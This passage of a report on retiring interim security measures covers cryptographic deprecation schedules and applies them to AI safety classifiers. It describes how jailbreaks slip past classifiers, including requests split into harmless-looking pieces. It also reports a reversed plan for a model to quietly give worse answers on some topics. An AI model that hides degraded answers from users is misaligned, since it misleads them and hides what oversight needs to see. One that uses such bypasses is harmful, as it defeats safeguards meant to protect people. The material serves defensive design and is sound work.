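TKIP and the Triple DES cap protected users of components that had already broken, while hybrid key exchange protects users in case a new component breaks. Two computers have to agree on a secret key before they can encrypt their traffic. A large quantum computer could break the conventional methods they have used for decades to do this. Post-quantum methods are meant to resist such a computer, but cryptographers have had less time to look for flaws in them. A hybrid exchange uses a conventional method and a post-quantum method and derives the key from both results, so an attacker has to break both methods to learn the key.

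The history of SIKE, a post-quantum key-exchange method, shows why it is worthwhile to combine a new method with a trusted one. In July 2022 NIST chose SIKE as one of a few candidates for further study in its post-quantum competition. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Google and Cloudflare had tested that version on real web connections in 2019, but they had combined it with X25519, a conventional method that cryptographers trust. Anyone who recorded those connections could break the SIKE half with the new attack but would still have to break X25519. If the companies had tested SIKE alone, an ordinary computer could now decrypt the recordings.

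The hybrid limited the damage, but with SIKE broken, a future quantum computer could read the recorded traffic by breaking X25519, and the companies cannot retroactively protect that traffic. Hybrids also make messages larger. X25519 sends 32 bytes in each direction, while ML-KEM-768, a NIST-approved post-quantum method that browsers now commonly pair with it, adds 1,184 bytes one way and 1,088 the other. The increase is minor for most web connections but can matter for small devices on slow networks. An owner can reasonably drop the conventional half when the new method has survived many years of attack, or when quantum computers have made the conventional half useless.

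### Moving from one weak cipher to another

A hasty interim measure may move users to a component with its own flaws. In 2011 an attack called BEAST recovered secrets from connections that used TLS 1.0, an early version of the protocol that secures web traffic. It exploited how TLS 1.0 linked encrypted blocks. The cipher RC4 does not encrypt in blocks, so it was not vulnerable to BEAST, and nearly every browser and server supported it. Many security specialists therefore advised websites to make RC4 their first choice.

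The advice to use RC4 was defensible in 2011, because BEAST had a working demonstration and nobody had shown a practical attack on RC4 in TLS. TLS 1.1 had already fixed the flaw behind BEAST, but few browsers and servers could use it. However, cryptographers had known for a decade that RC4's output was not quite random. In 2013 researchers used those irregularities to attack TLS, and by 2015 a complete attack took 75 hours. Browser makers removed RC4 between 2013 and 2015.

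Many servers then fell back to Triple DES. According to *Sweet32*, the website about the attack of the same name, their owners had ranked RC4 first and Triple DES second, and many of these servers also supported AES but ranked it lower. Triple DES use in Firefox peaked when Firefox dropped RC4. In about five years, users of such a server could have gone from a cipher exposed to the BEAST attack to RC4, and then to Triple DES just before the Sweet32 attack.

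Browser makers had found a better stopgap for BEAST. They changed how browsers divided data before encrypting it, which removed the predictability the attack needed and let users keep their existing cipher. Once most people had updated their browsers, website operators no longer had a reason to prefer RC4, but they had to change the setting back themselves, and many did not. An owner who recommends a substitute should therefore list its known weaknesses and tell users when to switch back.

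### Text-message codes as "restricted" authenticators

In SP 800-63B-4, the current revision of its guidelines for logging in, NIST gives one method of proving identity the status "restricted": codes sent over the public telephone network, by text message or voice call. The method is weak, but organisations still need it. SP 800-63B-4 replaced Grassi, Fenton and colleagues' *Digital Identity Guidelines* on 1 August 2025.

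The main problem with these codes is that the phone number may not stay with its owner. A criminal can persuade a phone company to move someone's number to another SIM card, and then receives that person's codes. NIST recommends that organisations look for signs of this, such as a recent SIM change, before they send a code. An organisation that uses the method must also:

- offer users at least one unrestricted alternative that gives the required level of assurance;
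- warn users about the risks and tell them about the alternatives;
- cover the additional risks to users in its risk assessment;
- write a plan for moving users to another method if NIST stops accepting this one.

These duties go further than NIST's "deprecated" status for algorithms, under which the user has to accept some risk. The difference makes sense because, as NIST points out, the organisation chooses the login method, but the account holder may lose money or private data if it fails, often without understanding the risk or being able to control it. A warning and an alternative give account holders some control.

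NIST still allows text-message codes because some government services for the public depend on them. But it bars codes sent by email, and it no longer accepts a method in which users compare two codes and tap to approve a login. Attackers had flooded people with such requests until some approved one just to stop the requests.

The restricted status is weak because it has no end date. SecurityWeek's *NIST Denounces SMS 2FA* reported that NIST had begun deprecating text-message codes in a July 2016 draft. Ten years later, agencies are still allowed to use them. The migration plan covers only the possibility that NIST will withdraw its approval, so an agency can comply for years without moving any users off text messages. NIST could fix this without an immediate ban by having agencies report the share of users who still rely on text messages and setting a date after which new accounts may not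 use them.

### Safety margins for classifiers

If a company's classifier breaks before a replacement is ready, the company can still make the existing one stricter. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this the "safety margin". For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

Setting the blocking threshold below the scores of harmful requests leaves a margin that is supposed to absorb small jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, harmful requests score 80 or more, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 20 points. If the owner blocks only scores of 80 and above, a request that would normally score 95 scores 75 and gets through. If the owner blocks scores of 50 and above, that request is still refused. The jailbreak then helps only with requests that would normally score between 50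 and 70, none of which are harmful. But the owner also blocks honest users' requests that score from 50 up to 80.

This example assumes that a jailbreak lowers the score by a limited amount. A request split into harmless-looking pieces might score close to zero at every step, and a margin wide enough to catch it would make the model unusable. The margin is useful against crude or narrow jailbreaks while the owner works on a better classifier, but it cannot make up for information the classifier doesn't receive.

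### Who bears the false positives

Anthropic has published refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.05% for newer versions of its classifiers and 0.38% for older versions. Out of a million harmless requests, the newer versions would block 500 and the older versions 3,800. These false positives do not fall evenly on users. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests come from people who work in security or biology, and all the false positives fall on them. The newer versions would then block 5% of their requests and the older versions 38%, enough to make the model useless for much of their work.

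Figures per session can also be misread. Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in under 5% of sessions. If a session has 20 requests and each has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 4.9% of sessions will include an intervention. So the figure is compatible with a low rate per request, but someone who uses the model for several sessions a day could still trigger a classifier every week.

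Individual errors show how wide a margin is. In the week of Fable 5's release, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered the safeguards, though the model answered it normally by the time the article appeared. Anthropic later narrowed its biology classifier after researchers complained, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*. An owner who measures false-positive rates on each field's own traffic and publishes them can find out where a margin is too wide without waiting for complaints.

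### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic reduces the harm from false positives by sending blocked requests to an older model and notifying the user. An honest user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and an attacker gets only what the older model can provide. This is safe only if the owner would let the older model answer the same request directly. Users lose less as the fallback model improves. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 at launch, and to the newer Opus 5 by the time of the biology change.

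Anthropic originally planned to hide one kind of restriction from users. Fable 5 would give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that researchers objected strongly, partly because they could no longer trust the model's answers, and Anthropic switched to a visible fallback the day after release.

Honest users who aren't told that the classifier has flagged them may act on a bad answer, and they can't report a false positive they don't know about. The owner then loses the evidence it needs to make the classifier more accurate. Notices do help attackers, who learn that they have been caught and can try something else, but this risk is usually worth taking for a temporary measure whose end depends on improving the classifier.

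Even a visible fallback makes the model harder to evaluate. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not test Fable 5 fully because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. With fallback, a score partly or wholly measures the older model, so testers need to record which model answered each question.

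### Verified access and data retention

Verified access lets an owner keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for people it has checked. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the groups that could use Mythos 5, the less guarded version of Fable 5: partners in Anthropic's defensive security project, the US government and approved biology researchers. Defenders with this access can continue work that the public classifiers would block. Independent researchers and small companies may be just as trustworthy but find it harder to prove. Verification does not stop a dishonest insider or someone who steals an approved account, so the owner still has to monitor use.

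An owner needs to build checks before it has to rely on them. For instance, the Fable 5 suspension affected every user only because Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days. It says this lets it study and stop jailbreaks, but acknowledges that the policy "carries real costs" with customers. The records are most useful after someone reports a new jailbreak, because the company can search them for earlier uses of the same technique. If an attacker had secretly used the technique for 45 days before the report, the records would cover only the last 30.

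*Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with trust based AI access* reports that Anthropic promised to use the retained data only for safety, and not to train new models. That promise covers only the company's own use of the data, so customers also have to consider that it could be stolen or that a court could order its disclosure. Some of the organisations that tried to test Fable 5 withheld their private prompts because of the retention policy, which reduced outside scrutiny of the model. The 30-day limit applies to how long Anthropic keeps each prompt, not to how long it will continue collecting them.

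### When to suspend the service

Suspending a service stops further harm through it but also ends every legitimate use. How much users lose depends on their alternatives. During the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic's customers still had its older models, so most could continue with a less capable one. A hospital whose only login system is suspended may have no alternative. Before suspending a whole service, an owner should check whether turning off one feature, such as running code or sending payments, would remove most of the risk.

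The order to suspend should also describe the problem and the test a repair must pass. The US directive gave no specifics, so Anthropic could not tell from it what would allow the models to return. The two sides had to work that out while customers waited. An owner can avoid some of this delay by agreeing on tests with its regulator and main customers before an emergency.

### How temporary measures become permanent

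A successful interim measure reduces the pressure to finish the replacement. One example is Triple DES, which NIST (2023) describes as an interim replacement for DES. AES became a standard in 2001, but NIST did not withdraw its approval of Triple DES until 1 January 2024. By then, banks, browser makers and equipment suppliers had spent decades building products around it, and each year of use had given more people a reason to ask for an extension.

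The harm from ending a measure is also easier to see than the harm from keeping it. If a browser maker disables an old cipher, people notice the same day that some websites have stopped working. If it keeps the cipher, the occasional victim of an attack may never find out why it succeeded. Similarly, a company that narrows a classifier's safety margin will get the blame if someone misuses the model, while a margin that is wider than necessary slows thousands of users down slightly. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it promised to keep reducing false positives but named no target or date for narrowing the cybersecurity margin.

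An expiry condition settles in advance what will end the temporary measure, who will decide, and what happens if nobody does. Owners need both a date and a test, because the date may arrive before the replacement is ready and the test may never be passed, especially if nobody is assigned to work towards it.

Whether a measure should lapse automatically on the date depends on what it does. The Triple DES cap let people keep using a weak component, so the permission could lapse automatically, and users who were not ready had to ask for an exception. But a safety margin protects people from a powerful model, and if it lapsed automatically, a late replacement would leave them without protection. Someone should therefore be required to make a decision on the date, and the margin should stay in place until they do.

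For example, a company might widen its classifier's margin on 1 March and make the head of safeguards responsible for ending it. The margin will return to normal when a new classifier has resisted at least as many adaptive attacks and refuses no more than 0.1% of harmless requests in any major field. If that has not happened by 1 June, the company must publish its current refusal rates and the reason for the delay, and may extend the margin for 90 days. After two extensions, it must either switch off the feature that makes the wider margin necessary or make that margin permanent.

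Some interim measures are worth keeping permanently. Monitoring for SIM changes would still be useful if fewer people used text-message codes, and a hybrid key exchange may be worth its extra kilobyte or two for a long time. But customers who accept 30 days of data retention during an emergency have not agreed to it indefinitely. An owner that wants to keep such a measure should justify it again, based on what it has caught and its drawbacks, and give customers a chance to object or leave.

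## Setting deprecation dates

A broken algorithm usually needs separate dates for new and old material, because people may have to check signatures on old contracts long after they should have stopped using the algorithm to sign new ones. In NIST's terms, a schedule gives the dates when the algorithm becomes deprecated and then disallowed for protecting new material. It also gives the date when legacy use begins for material that is already protected, and that use may last for decades.

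### SHA-1 from 2005 to 2030

Researchers announced a serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005. This table combines NIST's later policy statements with the dates in its Special Publication 800-131A.

| Date of the rule | New signatures and time stamps | Other new protection, such as HMACs | Old signatures and time stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Stop as soon as practical; SHA-2 compulsory after 2010 | Allowed | Not mentioned |
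| January 2011 | Deprecated until the end of 2013, then disallowed | Allowed | Legacy use |
| September 2012 and August 2015 | Agencies should stop | Allowed | Checking allowed |
| December 2022 | No change | Must end by 31 December 2030 | Allowed even after 2030 |

The 2006 statement did not list checking old signatures among the uses permitted after 2010, so an agency that followed it literally could no longer have verified its own archive. NIST's later rules covered this case. An owner can avoid this mistake by writing the rule for old material at the same time as the rule for new protection.

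NIST also postponed the end date for new signatures. In 2006 it had told agencies that they must use SHA-2 after 2010, but its 2011 guidance let them keep signing with SHA-1, at their own risk, for three more years. Nobody had produced a SHA-1 collision by the end of that period, so the delay probably did little damage, but NIST could not have known this when it granted the extension.

NIST can't inspect every system that uses SHA-1, so it enforces the final date through the companies that sell cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt and sign data. After 31 December 2030, it will move any validated module that still offers SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to a "historical" list, and NIST says the federal government will not be allowed to buy such modules. A company that validates a module with SHA-1 in March 2028 would therefore lose more than two of the usual five years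 of government sales, which gives it a reason to remove SHA-1 well before the deadline. NIST also warned companies not to wait until 2030, because its validation programme often has a backlog before a deadline.

This kind of enforcement works on purchases but does much less about equipment that agencies already own. An agency may keep using a module on the historical list if it decides the risk is acceptable. Vendors also face an unresolved problem. NIST says people may still need SHA-1 after 2030 to handle material protected earlier, and a module that can check old signatures has to contain SHA-1 in some form. When NIST announced the end date, it promised a transition strategy for validating modules, which vendors would expect to explain how to handle this.

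### The post-quantum schedule

NIST is now scheduling the much larger retirement of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of public-key methods, which protect most web connections and digital signatures. In 1994, Peter Shor published a method by which a large quantum computer could break both. Nobody is known to have built one capable of this, so the weakness is public but not yet usable.

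*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, November 2024 draft) divided methods vulnerable to quantum computers by their strength against ordinary computers. NIST had previously planned to disallow methods with 112 bits of strength, such as RSA with 2,048-bit keys, after 2030. The draft instead proposed deprecating them after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. Organisations would then not have had to move to longer RSA keys in 2030 and to post-quantum methods a few years later. Methods with at least 128 bits of strength would have stayed acceptable until they were disallowed after 2035.

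The final version, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), came out on 27 October 2026. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), it deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 at every approved key size. The change makes sense because longer keys add little protection against a quantum computer. Breaking 3,072-bit RSA would take a somewhat larger machine than breaking 2,048-bit RSA, but someone who can build the smaller machine can probably build the larger one before long. The schedule leaves out AES, SHA-2 and other methods that don't use public keys, since NIST believes those with at least 128 bits of strength will also resist quantum computers.

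NIST's dates apply to algorithms. Executive Order 14412, published as the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets earlier dates for the US government's most important systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out such orders, issued a memorandum two days later by its director, Vought (2026), *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. National security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, have separate rules, which ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* summarises.

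| Date | Requirement | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| From 2027 | New commercial products must support quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems |
| 2 January 2030 | Support TLS 1.3, the version of the web's security protocol best suited to post-quantum methods | Other federal agencies |
| By 2030 | Phase out old systems that cannot run quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems |
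| 31 December 2030 | Agree on keys with post-quantum methods | High-value, high-impact and other highly sensitive federal systems |
| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic-curve methods become deprecated | Users of NIST's standards |
| 31 December 2031 | Sign with post-quantum methods | High-value, high-impact and other highly sensitive federal systems |
| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic-curve methods become disallowed | Users of NIST's standards |

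An agency with a highly sensitive system can't use the deprecated status to put off its move until 2035. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) reports that NIST intends the period from 2030 to 2035 for lower-risk systems with old equipment. As with SHA-1, the government also plans to enforce the dates through purchasing. The order directs the council that writes federal purchasing rules to propose a rule requiring certain contractors to comply with NIST's cryptographic standards by the end of 2030. It also directs NIST to speed up the validation of modules, because slow validation could delay everyone else's move.

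Vought gave agencies 120 days to submit migration plans and told them to align the plans with NIST's transition report. The plans were due on 22 October, five days before NIST published the final report, and the memorandum linked to the 2024 draft. An agency that followed the draft might have planned to treat its stronger elliptic-curve signatures as acceptable until 2035, and would have had to correct the plan within a week. The memorandum calls each plan a "dynamic document", so agencies can revise them, but when a deadline depends on another document, that document's owner should publish it first.

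The final report's dates may soon change too. On 3 December 2026, 37 days after the report was published, NIST (2026) issued a statement on recent cryptographic research. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will publish a faster timeline but gave no new dates in the statement. NIST also said it would reassess how much longer the vulnerable algorithms can adequately protect digital infrastructure.

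The research that prompted the statement concerned the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are NIST's main post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys and for signing. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind both. The attack came from an internal AI research model. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, 21 independent cryptographers reviewed it and found that it falls far short of breaking either standard. At the sizes people use, it would take far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical.

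Speeding up a migration can make sense even when someone has just found a new attack on the replacement. RSA will certainly fail if a large enough quantum computer arrives, while the known attacks on ML-KEM would still be impractical. The reviewers therefore advised organisations to continue migrating and to build systems in which they can change algorithms quickly. An AI model's ability to find such attacks is also a reason to give less weight to any estimate of how long an algorithm will last.

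### Mosca's inequality

Because attackers can record encrypted data and decrypt it later, the owner has to finish migrating well before a quantum computer arrives. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, expressed this as an inequality. If X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years the migration will take and Z the number of years until someone can break the old method, then the owner is too late if

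X + Y > Z.

Suppose a hospital has to keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to migrate and expects a quantum computer in 12. The records it encrypts today are safe, because they need protection only until year 10. Those it encrypts in year 3 need protection until year 13, so an attacker could read them for the last year. Those it encrypts in year 7, just before it finishes migrating, need protection until year 17, so they would be exposed for their last 5 years. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have to finish migrating in 2 years.

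If the hospital can't move that fast, it can still reduce the damage by reordering the work. The systems that hold long-lived records should move in the first two years. Appointment reminders that must stay secret for only a year can wait until the end of the migration, since 1 + 7 is less than 12. NIST and OMB recommend prioritising in this way, which is more useful than setting a single date for everything an organisation owns.

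Z is the least certain number in the inequality. If the quantum computer arrives in 20 years, the hospital has 3 years to spare, but if it arrives in 8 years, the gap grows to 9 years. An owner should test several values of Z and consider how bad an early arrival would be.

The same arithmetic can be used to judge a deadline that someone else has set. Vought's memorandum says that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer may appear within the coming decade. Suppose one does at the end of 2036. Data that an agency encrypts with the old methods on the last permitted day of 2030 would stay secret for 6 years, and data that a lower-risk system encrypts at the end of 2035 would stay secret for 1 year. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" (FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration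 plans*). She was worried about attackers who are already collecting data.

The argument against an earlier deadline is that agencies might not meet it. NIST estimates that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. It published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so a transition at the usual speed would finish between 2034 and 2044. The 2030 deadline already requires agencies to move their most sensitive systems within little more than six years of that publication. The Vanguard USA also cites an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that agencies had not adequately prepared and that some had not fully identified their vulnerable systems. Both sides may be right. If so, some secrets will be exposed whatever the deadline, and the order in which agencies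 move their systems matters more than the final date.

Agencies have an extra year to replace signatures because a signature that proves identity at login doesn't have to keep anything secret afterward. Moody and colleagues explain that a login stays secure if the algorithm was secure at the time, even if someone breaks it later. They make an exception for devices that check signatures on software updates but cannot be updated to use a new algorithm. If such a device may still be in use when quantum computers arrive, its maker has to build in a quantum-resistant method from the start.

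Old signed documents may become less reliable than the status "legacy use" suggests. SHA-1 signatures from before the collision attacks remain fairly trustworthy, but an attacker with a quantum computer could calculate a signer's private key and forge a contract dated 2015. Once such attacks are possible, a signature alone would not prove a document's age. The owner would need other evidence, such as a time stamp made with a post-quantum signature before then.

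### When the inequality applies to AI safeguards

As with a login, a request that a safety classifier blocks leaves the attacker with nothing to record and unlock later. A jailbreak discovered next year won't reveal the answers to requests blocked this year. The attacker has to ask again, and by then the owner may have changed the classifier. X is therefore zero, and the owner only has to finish the replacement before the old classifier breaks.

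Once a jailbreak succeeds, the inequality no longer helps. The owner can't recall dangerous instructions the model has already given out, so replacing the classifier after that is too late. For such information, the owner needs a condition for suspending access instead of a deprecation date.

Models that people can download are closer to recorded encrypted data. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, an attacker can keep a copy and wait for someone to find a way around its safeguards. Here X is how long the model's dangerous abilities will remain dangerous, and Z is how long it will be until someone can remove the safeguards. The developer has to compare X and Z before it publishes the weights, because releasing a safer version later does not change the copies that others hold.

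### The payment-card industry's deadline for early TLS

A council founded by the large card companies maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which merchants that accept payment cards have to follow. In April 2015 the council ruled that SSL and early versions of TLS, the protocols that had protected most online payments, no longer counted as strong cryptography. It immediately barred merchants from using them in new systems and gave merchants until 30 June 2016 to stop using them in existing ones.

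In December 2015, about six months before the deadline for existing systems, the council moved it to 30 June 2018. It said that the technical change was simple, but that merchants, payment processors and banks had raised many business problems. A shop that turned off early TLS would have lost customers with old phones and browsers, and some merchants depended on suppliers that weren't ready.

The council attached conditions to the extra two years. Companies that provided payment services to merchants still had to offer a secure version of TLS by June 2016, so that merchants who were ready could move. New systems still couldn't rely on the old protocols. A merchant that kept using them had to write a risk mitigation and migration plan covering:

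- where it used the old protocols and what data they carried;
- the risks, and the controls it had added to reduce them;
- how it would watch for new attacks;
- how it would keep the old protocols out of new systems;
- a project plan that ended by 30 June 2018.

Some card terminals could keep using the old protocols after 2018 if their operators showed that the known attacks did not work on them. This exception was sensible because the best-known attacks relied on web browser features that card terminals don't have.

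The council's extension was better than a simple delay because it kept the number of affected systems from growing and gave assessors a written plan to check before the new deadline. But a written plan is weak evidence of progress, since a merchant could have described its systems accurately in 2016 and changed nothing until 2018. An owner who grants an extension should also ask for a number that ought to fall, such as the share of connections that still use the old protocol, and set a date by which it must halve.

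### Certainty and slippage

A published date helps people plan only if they believe it, and each extension makes the next date less believable. Suppose a company saves $100,000 by not migrating this year, but will lose $400,000 if it misses a deadline that the owner enforces. If p is the chance of an extension, the expected loss from waiting is (1 − p) × $400,000. With no chance of an extension, the company should migrate. If it thinks an extension is 80% likely, its expected loss is $80,000, which is less than the $100,000 it saves, so waiting looks cheaper. If enough companies reason this way, few will be ready, and the owner will have to grant the extension they expected.

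But an owner who never moves a date may also cause harm. If half of all shops had been unable to take card payments on 1 July 2016, some would have looked for ways around the standard, and customers would have suffered for the sake of fixing a weakness that attackers had seldom used against them. The owner can reduce this risk by asking users about a date before setting it. For example, in their 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky proposed to retire a group of 224-bit hash functions at the end of 2030 and asked reviewers whether that would be an unacceptable burden.

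Dates can also be brought forward, as those for federal post-quantum migration were in June 2026 and may be again. An organisation that planned to finish on the last permitted day then has to rush, while one that started early may not need to change its plans. Owners should publish the reasons that would make them bring a date forward, such as a demonstration of a quantum computer above a certain size, so that users can watch for the same signs.

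A deadline is easier to keep if the owner divides it into smaller ones. Rules for new purchases can take effect first, as they do for national security systems. The owner can then require an inventory, a working pilot, and finally the removal of the old component. Vought's memorandum follows this pattern, with planning in 2026 and 2027, pilots in 2027 and 2028, priority systems by 2030 and 2031, and the rest by 2035. If most agencies have no working pilots at the end of 2028, OMB will know that the main deadline is at risk two years before it arrives.

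### Expiry dates for classifiers

Long deprecation schedules suited SHA-1 because attacks on it became cheaper over many years and everyone could follow their progress. A safety classifier can look sound one day and have a working universal jailbreak the next, so customers would learn very little about how long they can rely on it from a promise to retire it in four years.

It is better to put an expiry date on the classifier's approval. The owner approves the classifier for a limited period and for a particular risky use, such as guarding a model that can write attack code. The approval lapses at the end of that period unless the classifier has passed a new test. NIST's five-year validations work this way, though five years would be far too long for a classifier. If the approval lapses, the owner should keep the classifier switched on but restrict or suspend the risky use until the test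 is done.

The length of the period should depend on how quickly attackers find new breaks. Suppose that breaks occur at random, on average T days after a repair, and that the chance of a break is the same every day. The chance that the classifier is still unbroken after t days is then

e^(−t/T).

If T is 30 days, the classifier has a 79% chance of surviving a week, 37% of surviving 30 days and 5% of surviving 90 days. A test every three months would nearly always come too late. If T is 180 days, the chance of surviving 90 days is 61%, which may be acceptable for a moderate-risk use. Secret jailbreaks will make the owner's estimate of T too high.

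A fixed approval period doesn't account for events before it ends, so the owner also needs triggers, which are measurements that end the approval early. Some of the best methods for measuring how a classifier gets worse come from malware research.

### Measuring decay with TESSERACT

A malware detector trained on examples of harmful and harmless programs becomes less accurate as programmers write new kinds of both, a problem researchers call concept drift. Many early studies missed this decline because they mixed programs from several years and split them at random into training and test sets. A detector could then be trained on a program from 2016 and tested on one from 2014, which is impossible in real use.

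In *TESSERACT* (2019), Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues proposed a fairer test with three rules. Every training example must be older than every test example. Harmful and harmless programs tested together must come from the same period, or the detector may simply learn to tell old programs from new ones. The share of malware in the test must match the share that users meet, because too much malware makes false positives look less important.

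They measured performance in each month after training and combined the results into a score called the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the performance in month k and there are N months, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

AUT is roughly the average height of the performance curve, and 1 is a perfect score. Suppose detector A scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in four successive months, while detector B scores 0.75, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.7. A is better at first, but its AUT is 0.68 and B's is 0.73. An owner who can't retrain for several months should choose B.

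Pendlebury and colleagues applied the method to about 130,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on the first year and tested them on the next two. They measured performance with F1, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms. Earlier papers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. Over the 24 months, Drebin's AUT was about 0.58 and MaMaDroid's about 0.32.

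The owner of a safety classifier can similarly freeze a copy of it, collect the new attacks that appear each month and measure how many the frozen copy catches. If the catch rate usually drops below an acceptable level in the fourth month, the approval should expire after three. The monthly curve is more useful than the AUT for setting this date, because the AUT is an average and can stay high for some time after the classifier has become unsafe.

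However, the method needs correct labels. Antivirus companies eventually identify most widespread malware, but a company that runs an AI model may never learn that a harmless-looking conversation helped someone plan an attack. Its monthly test contains only attacks that somebody noticed, so the test probably overstates how well the classifier works.

### Measuring unfamiliarity with Transcend

Roberto Jordaney, Kumar Sharad and colleagues tried to detect decay before the labels arrive. Their system, *Transcend* (2017), checks how well each new program fits the class the detector assigned it. It scores each program by how much it differs from the other members of its class, then calculates the share of the class's known members that score at least as high as the new program. The researchers call this share the credibility of the decision.

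Suppose a detector labels a new app harmless. If 600 of 1,000 known harmless apps are at least as unusual as the new one, the credibility is 0.6 and the app is a typical member of the class. If only 12 are, the credibility is 0.012. The owner sets a minimum credibility for each class, based on past decisions known to be right or wrong, and sends any decision below it to a person for review. If the share of decisions below the minimum rises from 1% to 5% in a few weeks, the detector is probably receiving apps unlike those it was trained on and needs retraining.

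This works well when the world changes for reasons unrelated to the detector. It works less well against a deliberate bypass, because the attacker is trying to produce harmful material that the detector will score as typical of harmless material. If the attacker succeeds, the detector makes a wrong decision with high credibility. The pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues adapted to get past SnapGuard worked in much this way, and so would a harmful request split into harmless pieces.

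Attacks may also be too rare to affect the average. Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day and about 1,000 of them normally fall below the minimum credibility. Chance alone would make that number vary by about 30 from day to day. Even if twenty attacks all fell below the minimum, they would raise the number only to 1,020, and nobody would notice so small an increase. But a harmless event, such as a school chemistry exam, might add several hundred unusual requests and set off the alarm.

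### Choosing the triggers

An owner therefore needs separate triggers for gradual decay and deliberate bypasses. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real owner would set them based on how much harm a failure could cause.

| Measurement | Trigger | What it detects | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last adaptive test | 60 days | Breaks that nobody has reported | Retest, or suspend the risky use |
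| Success of hired attackers | More than 1 of 20 target tasks within 100 attempts each | Deliberate bypasses | Restrict the risky use and begin a repair |
| Confirmed outside report | Any universal jailbreak | Deliberate bypasses | Restrict the risky use the same day |
| Share of new attacks caught | Below 90% for two months | Gradual decay | Retrain, then repeat the adaptive test |
| Share of decisions with low credibility | Twice the normal level for a week | New kinds of use, and crude attacks | Review a sample by hand |
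| Refusals of harmless requests | Above 0.2% in any major field | Excessive blocking | Adjust the threshold, then repeat the adaptive test |

The owner should set these numbers before the tests begin, because after seeing the results it may be tempted to choose a limit that its classifier already meets. Someone outside the product team should decide whether a trigger has been reached, since suspending a popular feature costs that team revenue.

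Too many triggers can be as bad as too few. If harmless events set off an alarm every week, staff will learn to ignore it, so the owner should check each limit against several months of past traffic. An alarm based on credibility should normally lead only to a review, while a confirmed universal jailbreak justifies an immediate restriction.

An owner can also use expiry dates and triggers to decide when to stop renewing a classifier. If successive versions of a design lose approval early for the same reason, another 60-day renewal is unlikely to help. The owner should then set a final retirement date for the design, as NIST did for SHA-1, and use the remaining time to prepare a different design.

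## Moving to the replacement safeguard

After a replacement is chosen and a date announced, someone still has to find every use of the old component, make it replaceable, run old and new side by side, test the new one, switch users in stages, remove the old one and measure what remains. Most of the failures described below happened because the old component stayed where an attacker could reach it, even though a sound replacement existed.

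### Finding every use

*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to start with the data they most need to protect and list the code, libraries, hardware and protocols that protect it. Automated tools can search for algorithms and key lengths, and suppliers can list the cryptographic components in each product. The organisation then ranks the results so that it moves its most important systems first.

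Such an inventory can still miss a use that nobody thinks of as cryptography. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a spying program. Its makers had used a collision in MD5, a hash function older than SHA-1, to forge a certificate that let Flame pass as a Windows update. Researchers had published MD5 collisions in 2004, and another team had used one to forge a certificate in 2008. But a Microsoft service that handled licences for remote-desktop software was still issuing certificates signed with MD5, and Windows trusted them because they led back to Microsoft's root certificate.

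Microsoft might have found this service by starting with the root certificates Windows trusted, listing every service allowed to issue certificates under each one, and checking which hash function each service used. A list of products that contain MD5 would have been less useful, because the danger came from which certificates Windows would accept.

The owner of a safety classifier can work backwards from the model in the same way. The owner should list every route a request can take to reach the model, including the company's own apps, the API, cloud resellers and internal tools, and record which version of the classifier guards each one.

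### Making the component exchangeable

Cryptographic agility is the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the system that uses them. Barker and colleagues add that the change should preserve security and keep the system running.

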